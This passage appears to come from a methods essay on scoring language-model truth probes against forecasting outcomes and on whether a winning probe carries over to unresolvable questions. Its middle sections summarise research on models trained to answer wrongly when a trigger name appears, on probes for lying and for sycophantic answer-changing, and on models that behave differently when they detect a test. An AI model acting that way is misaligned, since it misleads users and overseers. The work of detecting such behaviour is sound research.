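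Naming a single source precisely doesn't solve the problem either. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a market on whether Elon Musk's government-efficiency department would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The rules named a tracking website, which showed more than $3 billion in cuts, but that figure came from the department's own false claims.

### How often rulings go wrong

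Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. This figure doesn't measure how often contracts resolve incorrectly, because users may leave a wrong answer unchallenged and voters may choose the right one. There were more than 1,150 disputes in the first months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In autumn 2025, they had language models search the web, write 14,073 questions based on news and company forecasts, and filter them down to 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of the year.

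In January 2026, three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 also examined the 131 questions on which the copies disagreed. A human expert then independently resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions.

The models made four mistakes on those 100 questions. They got one "yes" and one "no" wrong, and answered two questions that they should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

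The expert annulled three of the 100 questions because the required data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate from these three that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, and claim this is better than Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the difference could be due to chance. Their questions also resolved within about three months, and as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* explains, questions that run longer are more likely to become ambiguous because the world has more time to change.

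The language models annulled 5 of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%. Gemini's agents on their own would have annulled none, since they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources. The models also had trouble with searchable databases and with events that might have happened without much publicity. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. Gemini's agents got it wrong because the lack of search results did not mean nothing had happened.

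Mistaken rulings may be more common on disagreement questions than on others. Two candidates may disagree because a question's wording allows two readings, which also makes the question hard to rule on. If 40 of 1,000 rulings are wrong and 10 of those are among the 50 disagreement questions, the error rate for that group is 20%, compared with 4% overall. The team should therefore check the disagreement questions by hand. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking 50 would take about 11 hours.

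### What mistakes do to the comparison

Suppose own belief is right on a share p of the disagreements and a share e of the rulings is wrong at random. Own belief gets the point if it is right and the ruling is correct, or if both are wrong. Its observed share of wins, p′, is therefore:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives:

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Random errors at rate e thus multiply own belief's edge by 1 − 2e, and the number of disagreements needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)². At an error rate of 5%, the edge is 0.9 times as large and the team needs 1.23 times as many disagreements. If the better candidate is right on 70% of them, the number needed rises from 47 to about 58.

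Errors that lean toward accepted opinion do much more damage. Suppose a hurried adjudicator follows accepted opinion on a random 10% of the disagreements instead of checking the facts. This changes the ruling only where own belief was right, and there the point goes to human belief instead. Own belief's true win rate of 60% therefore falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The table shows how many disagreements the team would then need for the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

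| Rulings | Own belief's observed win rate | Disagreements needed |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60% | 194 |
| 5% wrong at random | 59% | 240 |
| 10% wrong at random | 58% | 304 |
| 10% simply follow accepted opinion | 54% | about 1,220 |

In the last row, only 6% of the rulings are wrong. If the adjudicator followed accepted opinion on more than one in six disagreements, the rulings would favor human belief more often than own belief, and extra questions would make the team more confident in the wrong candidate.

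Such errors are plausible. A rule that relies on a consensus of news reports will produce them whenever reporters share a mistake, and so will a vote that penalizes the minority.

Even random errors in the rulings can reverse a ranking by Brier score. Suppose 97% of a group of events happen, and own belief gives each a probability of 0.98 while human belief gives 0.90. Own belief is closer to the truth, but if 5% of the rulings are wrong at random, only 92.3% of the events will resolve as "yes", and human belief will get the better score. The sign test doesn't have this problem, because the factor 1 − 2e stays positive as long as fewer than half the rulings are wrong. This is another reason to report the number of correct predictions beside the Brier score.

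### Experimental results as rulings

An experiment produces measurements, and someone has to turn them into a yes or no. Suppose the question is whether an alloy will stretch by less than 1% in 1,000 hours, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. If the alloy really stretches by 0.8%, the chance of a wrong ruling is about 2%. If it stretches by 0.95%, the chance is 31%. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation and lowers the 31% chance to about 16%.

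Results can also fail to replicate. A trial might have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 5% chance of a positive result for one that doesn't. If 20 of 100 drugs work, testing each drug once will, on average, detect 16 of the working drugs, miss 4 and give 4 false positives. Eight of the 100 rulings would be wrong, and the false positives, a fifth of all positive results, would tend not to replicate.

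If the team required two positive trials before accepting that a drug works, the expected number of false positives would fall from 4 to 0.2, but the number of effective drugs it missed would rise from 4 to about 7. One larger trial may be a better use of the money.

Choosing the analysis after seeing the data adds errors. If a researcher tries five independent analyses of a drug that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the figure is lower in practice, but still above 5%. The team should deposit its exact analysis plan, including how it will treat missing data and broken equipment, along with its predictions.

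Repeating only the surprising results is especially harmful. Suppose each measurement gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a laboratory repeats a test only when the result contradicts its engineers, then reports the second result. On disagreement questions where own belief is right and the engineers are wrong, both measurements must be correct for own belief to get the point, which happens 81% of the time. Where the engineers are right, own belief gets the point only if both measurements are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. With a true win rate of 60%, own belief's observed win rate is:

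0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49

Without any repeats, it would have been 58%. The policy of repeating only certain tests, though it looks careful, turned a clear lead into a slight deficit. The laboratory should repeat every test the same number of times or choose at random which ones to repeat.

### Writing criteria and judging blind

In the criteria for resolving a question, a number is safer than a word like "suit" or "permanent". The criteria also need separate deadlines for the event and for the evidence, such as "a sale by May 31, shown by documents published by June 30". If official figures are likely to change, the team should decide beforehand whether the original or the revised figure counts.

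The resolution rule should name at least two independent sources, a replacement for each, and what happens if the sources conflict. The list of sources can stay out of the prompt so that a record candidate can't adapt to a particular source. Any condition that changes the meaning of the statement, such as an exclusion for death, must be in the prompt.

A team can test its criteria before recording any predictions. It could give three people the criteria and ten invented endings, such as "the leader dies in office" or "the company announces the sale a day late", and ask each person to rule on every ending. If they disagree, the question needs rewriting.

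The adjudicators should be people who didn't help find the probes, and they shouldn't know the candidates' answers. They also shouldn't know which questions are disagreement questions, because they would then know which rulings matter. To hide this, the team can mix the 50 disagreement questions with 50 others, which doubles the work to about 22 hours.

Two adjudicators who work separately can catch each other's mistakes, but they catch fewer if their errors have a common cause. Copies of one language model may share many errors. In Bosse and colleagues' study, two copies of the agent with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a differently prompted copy on 100 or more.

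Neither the model that contains the probes nor a closely related model should resolve the questions. When such a model can't find the answer, it may give the one it already represents as likely, and the resulting errors would favor the own-belief candidate.

### Annulment and disputed questions

Annulling a bad question gives no candidate a point. If the decision to annul is unrelated to the outcome, the only effect is a smaller sample. For example, if own belief is right on 30 of 50 disagreements and the team annuls a random third of them, the expected score is about 20–13, and the win rate stays at 60%.

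But surprising outcomes are more likely to cause disputes. If the team voids a third of the questions on which accepted opinion was wrong and none of the others, the score becomes 20–20, and own belief loses its lead even though every remaining ruling is correct.

Metaculus warns about questions that can realistically end only as "yes" or annulled. For example, nobody may be able to prove that a company did *not* secretly sell its customers' data. If ten of 100 such accusations turn out to be true and the team annuls the rest, every scored outcome is a "yes", and a candidate that gives all the accusations high probabilities will get an excellent score. The team can instead ask whether a court or regulator will announce a finding by a certain date, with "no" as the answer if none does. The question is then about an announcement, so the statement should mention the announcement too.

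Even an annulment for missing data can depend on events. If a government shutdown stops the publication of economic figures, questions from an unusual period are removed. A candidate feature that had predicted the shutdown might have done especially well on those questions.

The deposited criteria should include the grounds for annulling a question. Where possible, the person who applies them should see the question and the state of its sources but not the outcome. An adjudicator who knows the outcome may be quicker to call the question's wording unclear when the result is unwelcome than when it is expected.

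The team should also report how much the result depends on the disputed questions. Suppose own belief wins 35–15, but six of those questions were disputed and own belief won five of them. The p-value for all 50 questions is 0.7%. Without the disputed ones, the score is 30–14 and the p-value is 2.3%. If all six were instead decided for human belief, the score would be 30–20 and the p-value about 20%.

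## Applying the chosen feature where no outcome will ever arrive

After the outcomes have been ruled on, one probe may clearly have performed best on questions about floods, elections and furnace tests. The team may then want to apply it to the question of whether an earthquake started the fire that destroyed a Bronze Age palace. This question is unresolvable, meaning that no decisive outcome will be available at any acceptable cost or delay. The probe will still produce a number, but that number is useful only if the question has a true answer and the probe tracks it as it did for the floods.

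### Kinds of unresolvable question

| Kind | Example | Is there a fact? | Closest question that resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost past fact | Did an earthquake start the palace fire? | Yes | What a planned excavation or sealed archive contains |
| Counterfactual | Would crime have fallen if the city had cut its police budget? | Often, but sometimes only a probability | The result of a randomized trial |
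| Far future | Will the sea be a meter higher in 2300? | There will be | The sea level in one year and in ten |
| Unobservable cause | Does dark matter consist of particles? | Yes, on most views | A measurement on which rival theories disagree |
| A model's own intentions | Would the model hide a flaw in its code if nobody could find it? | It depends on the meaning of "intention" | What the model does in a staged test |
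| Moral or political claim | Should rich countries accept more refugees? | Disputed | The factual claims behind the argument |

Lost facts about the past are the clearest case, because the earthquake either started the fire or didn't, even if no evidence remains. Philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about whether statements about undecided future events are already true, but the team needs only a probability. The sea will have some level in 2300 whether or not anyone scores the forecast. Unobservable causes also raise little difficulty here, since even van Fraassen doesn't deny there is a fact about what dark matter is.

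It is less clear whether counterfactuals have a definite truth value. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, the claim about crime is true if crime falls in the possible situations most like ours in which the city cuts the budget. But the city could have closed police stations or reduced overtime, with different effects, and it may be indeterminate which of these is more like what really happened. Chance can also leave a counterfactual without a definite truth value. If nobody tossed a coin, the best feature reading for "it would have landed heads" is 0.5.

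If "intention" refers to something in a model's weights and activations that guides its later output, then there is a fact about what the model intends. The answer may vary with the prompt, so the question has to specify a situation. The model could also have an intention without representing any statement about it as true, and a truth feature would then miss it.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Others hold that such claims express attitudes or are true only relative to a culture. If there is no moral fact about refugees, a truth feature should give an intermediate reading, whereas a feature that tracks accepted opinion may give a confident one. The team can at least test the probe on the empirical parts of the argument, such as whether new arrivals lower local wages.

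### The argument for transfer

The case for using the winner on the palace fire has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The candidates are few, and each has fixed weights and a fixed prompt.
2. One of them wins on questions that resolve.
3. The winner computes the same thing on questions that don't resolve.
4. Therefore the winner tracks truth on those questions too.

The deposited files show that the candidates are few and fixed, and the outcomes show which one performs best, but neither shows that the chosen feature represents the same thing outside the tested questions. A fixed probe always applies the same weights to the activations, but the model may use that direction for different purposes on different subjects, just as a voltmeter reading may indicate temperature on one wire and pressure on another.

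The conclusion also requires an assumption missing from the list, that the model's own belief about the palace is correct. Even if the winning feature reads that belief, the belief may be wrong. Training text about floods contains many correct answers, and representing them helps a model predict text. No text gives a confirmed cause for the palace fire. Training can reward the model for predicting what archaeologists write about the fire, but the model must infer anything beyond that, for instance from what it has learned about earthquakes and burned buildings.

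### A feature that switches

A switching feature could track truth on every question that will have an outcome and accepted opinion on every other question. On the alloy test, it and the own-belief feature both give 0.85. On the palace fire, the own-belief feature might give the earthquake 0.70, while the switching feature gives 0.20 because most archaeologists blame raiders. We cannot tell the two features apart by resolving more questions, because they give the same probability wherever an outcome can arrive.

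Nelson Goodman described this kind of problem in the 1950s with an invented color. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit both descriptions equally well.

One reply is that the switch is more complex than plain truth, because it also requires opinion and a way to tell which questions will resolve. It is therefore less likely to be a simple feature that a search would find. If each extra bit of description halves the prior probability, a switch that takes three more bits than plain truth starts out one-eighth as probable. Outcomes never change that ratio, so the argument depends entirely on the estimate of complexity.

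For linear probes, some simple algebra supports the reply. Let t be 1 if the model represents a statement as true, o be 1 if accepted opinion favors it, and s be 1 if the question will resolve. Each is otherwise 0. A linear probe classifies the statement as true when w₁t + w₂o + w₃s is greater than some threshold c. To act as a switch, it must follow t when s = 1 and o when s = 0:

- If t = 1 and o = 0, it needs w₁ + w₃ > c and w₁ ≤ c, so w₃ must be positive.
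- If t = 0 and o = 1, it needs w₂ + w₃ ≤ c and w₂ > c, so w₃ must be negative.

No weights satisfy both conditions, so a linear probe can't build the switch from these three signals. It can read the switch only if the model has already computed it.

However, computing something very similar would help a model predict text. Later text usually contains the right answer when people can check a claim, but keeps repeating accepted opinion when they can't. A feature for what people will end up writing would therefore follow truth in the first case and opinion in the second, with no explicit switch. The record candidate could behave in much the same way. Goodman made the related point that whether green or grue seems simpler depends on the terms a language starts with.

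A linear probe that mixes two features can also imitate a switch, and it is no more complex than other linear probes. Suppose t and o now range from −1 for false to 1 for true, and a probe computes 0.9t + 0.3o. If the model strongly represents a statement as true (t = 1) and opinion is strongly against it (o = −1), the result is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the probe follows the model's belief. On an unresolvable question, the model may have only a weak view, such as t = 0.2. If opinion is still strongly against the statement, the result is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, so the probe follows opinion.

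Simplicity is therefore a fair reason to dismiss an arbitrary switch, but it does little to rule out a feature that tracks what people will write or a probe that mixes belief with opinion.

### Evidence that truth probes carry over

Researchers can test a probe on a new subject if they already know the answers. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

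Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that directions that separate true from false statements on one subject often do so on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examined how much of this success wording alone could explain, by training a classifier on the same statements without access to a language model. After training on number comparisons, the classifier was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the published probes for two Llama 2 models were both 97% accurate, so their transfer clearly involved more than wording. But when probes trained on "larger than" statements were tested on "smaller than" statements, their accuracy was only 7% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one.

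In broader tests, reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and behavior that people generally consider ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

The probes succeed on fiction and ethics, but so would a feature for what people accept as correct. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only in a story, and the labels for ethical behavior reflect common judgment. The transfer to ethics therefore can't show whether the probes track moral facts, if there are any, or moral opinion.

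The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to match the answer of a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model had instructions to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. Probes from four of the truth types did better on the first kind in the original 70B model (0.74) than in the version trained further as a chat assistant (0.62). This matters for questions about a model's intentions because a probe that works on facts about the world may fail when the model's output differs from its belief.

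### Evidence that they don't

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They mainly report results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics. The weights of most pairs of probes pointed in very different directions (cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

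Ying and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading because it gives equal weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. When they weighted each direction by the variation in the test data, the similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one did on the other's data (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary measure). But this calculation needs a probe trained on the new subject, so it can't be used to predict success on a subject without answers.

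The studies also report different but compatible results from training on many subjects together. Ying and colleagues found a single probe that worked on everything they tested, including both kinds of lying, but they had trained it on examples from every subject in the test. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets, tested on the seventh, and still saw large drops. A general truth direction may exist, but a search won't necessarily find it without examples from the subject in question, and we have no such examples for unresolvable questions. However, Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets did give robust transfer to new tasks.

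A probe trained on easy statements can fail on harder ones about the same subject. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." It worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but much less well on claims about how many of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present but the two-city probe did not detect it. Explaining a palace fire also requires combining many facts, so a probe that performed best on one-step questions could fail in the same way.

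Poulis and colleagues also found that a probe's performance depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe for simple statements was almost perfect on new simple statements and almost perfectly reversed on negated ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Their four models had at most about 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

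The same procedure can also succeed in one model and fail in another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat always giving the more common answer. On a new dataset, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of that margin. The figures for Gemma and Qwen were −54% and −14%, so on average their probes did worse than always giving the more common answer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that, for two measures of uncertainty, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in roughly opposite orders. Using trivial facts to decide which end of a probe means "true" may therefore give the right answer for floods but the wrong one for ancient history.

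Perfect or near-perfect scores aren't always good evidence either. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for deception scored 1.000 in every transfer between geography, science and history, but all three sets used the same template for the lies. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports scores above 0.99 on a new dataset for four of its five models. But the models had been trained to give wrong answers, and the probes may have detected traces of that training.

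*The Truth Was Never Gone* provides the closest parallel to the switching feature. It compared five wordings of a task, four of which contained a particular cue. At layer 8, probes fitted to one wording with the cue averaged 0.948 on the others with the cue and 0.497 on the wording without it. Deeper layers reduced this problem, and by layer 24 the lowest score for any pair of wordings was 0.699. If questions that resolve share a cue, such as a deadline, a probe could beat the other candidates on all of them and still be useless on questions that lack the cue.

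### Stress tests without convenient data

Canavan and colleagues tested methods for finding truth on a hard task without labels for that task. They included label-free methods, such as contrast-consistent search, and easy-to-hard probes, which learned from labels on an easy task, comparing numbers. They argue that standard datasets are unrealistically convenient in three ways, and they built new ones without those conveniences.

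The first convenience is that nothing in the data is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a line in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, whereas adding extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and changing the tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was probably more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, so these methods may also be less accurate on questions where experts have published opinions.

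They also used politicians' statements with labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, all methods except some ensembles gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. On comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness when the prompt asked about explicitness.

A balanced mix of true and false examples is another convenience. When every solution in the training set was correct, label-free probes did much worse on new mathematics problems. When every solution was wrong, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better, which surprised the researchers. The researchers then tried to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those training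 sets, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

Finally, standard datasets contain only questions with definite answers. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with normative political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the politics. They measured this as the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the mathematical scores. The share is 50% when the two sets of scores look alike and approaches 100% when the political scores all cluster in the middle. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method was below 60%. At 60%, the political scores still vary about 80% as widely as the mathematical ones, if the two averages are equal. An extreme score on a moral claim is therefore not evidence that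 the probe has found a moral fact.

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible improvements. One combined label-free training with labels from the easy task. The other combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the rest or by its score on the easy task. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They acknowledge that some of the datasets were artificial, and the mixture of mathematics and politics let some methods sort examples by source. Their main warning still applies to unresolvable questions, because without labels a method can fail unnoticed.

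*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) suggests that it is also hard to screen out questions that have no answer before using the probe. Probes trained to detect unanswerable problems in one mathematics dataset scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another. But probes trained on questions whose answers nobody knows scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of those datasets, although they were almost perfect on their own data.

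Label-free methods can still outperform people when the model already represents the right concept. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for sets of labels that were logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. This method identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for human annotators. It did no better than chance when the "better" poem was secretly defined as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model did not already connect the sun with quality.

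### Models trained to answer wrongly

A more direct way to look for switching is to build a model whose output switches and test whether a probe's output switches too. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for example, the models were trained to give sums whose first digit was one too high.

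They fitted probes only to Alice's prompts and then used them on Bob's. A score of 0% means the probe was as misleading as one trained on Bob's answers, and 100% means it was as good as one trained on the correct answers with Alice. The best method reached 89%, or 75% when trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Most probes in middle layers still tracked the correct answer after the output had switched to the wrong one, though in later layers they sometimes followed the output.

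Mallen and colleagues recommend avoiding those later layers by using the earliest layer whose margin over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, its margin is 0.40, so the team would take the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88.

Contrast-consistent search reached 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. It did worse with the hard questions included, even though it needs no labels. A team may therefore do better to search for candidates using only ordinary questions, leaving out the unresolvable ones.

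These experiments are good evidence that a model's output can switch without its internal representation switching too. But the training rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question whenever Alice's name appeared, so representing those answers remained useful. Training has never rewarded the model for the true answer about the palace fire under any prompt.

### Testing on questions treated as unresolvable

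The best available check is to pretend that some resolvable questions are unresolvable. A team with six fields, such as elections, prices, weather, alloys, drug trials and sealed excavation records, could proceed as follows:

1. Record every candidate's probability for every question, as in the ordinary test.
2. Choose a winner using only questions from five of the fields that resolve within a month. Fix its direction and calibration with questions from those fields too.
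3. Treat the sixth field, and all longer horizons, as unresolvable. Nobody may use their outcomes to change the choice.
4. When the answers arrive, score the winner and its rivals on these questions.

Suppose the own-belief feature wins 35–15 on the short questions. A score of 34–16 on the excavation records would support the claim that this result carries over to them, and 24–26 would count against it. A score of 24–26 could arise because the probe measures something else in those records, or because the model's beliefs about archaeology are no more accurate than archaeologists'. The team can compare the model's written forecasts in that field with people's to help decide which explanation is right.

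The team should then repeat the exercise, leaving out each field in turn. If the better candidate is right on 70% of disagreements, each field needs about 47 disagreements, or 282 across all six. If the candidates disagree on 5% of questions, finding that many disagreements takes about 5,600 questions.

Even then, there are only six fields. If the winner failed in 39% of all fields, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in six chosen at random. With twenty successes in twenty fields, the corresponding failure rate would be about 14%. Adding questions within a field does not narrow the range of plausible failure rates.

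### What the check leaves untested

Every question in the check eventually has an outcome, so the check can detect a feature that behaves differently on elections than on archaeology, or over one month than over one year, but it cannot detect a feature that behaves differently on questions that will never resolve.

The team can make such a switch harder by wording the held-out questions like the unresolvable ones, without deadlines or named thresholds, which are obvious signs that someone will check the answer. The team can also train a probe to tell the two sets apart from the activations. If it succeeds easily, the model has the information that a switch would need. The most useful held-out questions are those that seemed unresolvable until recently, such as the contents of a letter that someone has just found in an attic, but they are rare and the team can't plan for them.

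We can also check, without outcomes, whether the winner disagrees with the human-belief candidate about as often on unresolvable questions as on resolvable ones. If they disagree on 5% of resolvable questions, we would expect about 50 disagreements on 1,000 unresolvable ones. If there are only two, the winner has probably switched to tracking accepted opinion, or the model has no information beyond it. If there are 50, the winner isn't simply matching accepted opinion, but its answers could still be wrong.

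Another weakness of staged tests of a model's intentions is that the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Moral claims can't be checked against outcomes at all, because no later event will show which answer was right.

Relying on forecasting platforms for questions makes the untested area larger. Their questions mostly concern elections, prices, conflicts and other public events with prompt, official records. Metaculus prefers questions that take only minutes to resolve, which excludes much of history and science. Suppose 900 of a team's 1,000 questions are about politics and economics. If the candidate features disagree on 5% of questions, the other 100 will provide about five disagreements, too few to draw a conclusion from. If the team picks its held-out questions at random, about 90% of them will also be about politics and economics, so the team could mistake the check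 for a test of transfer to other subjects.

The team should therefore set a quota for each field, fill the gaps with experiments and sealed data, and favor fields that resemble the intended use. For the palace fire, 50 disagreements about unopened excavation records would be more useful than 500 about elections.

The team still has to decide how much weight to give the probe. After six successes in six fields, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives a 7/8 chance of success in a seventh. But the palace fire isn't another field of the same kind, so the team might lower the figure to 0.6. If the probe gives the earthquake a probability of 0.70 and archaeologists give it 0.20, a reasonable combined estimate is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50.
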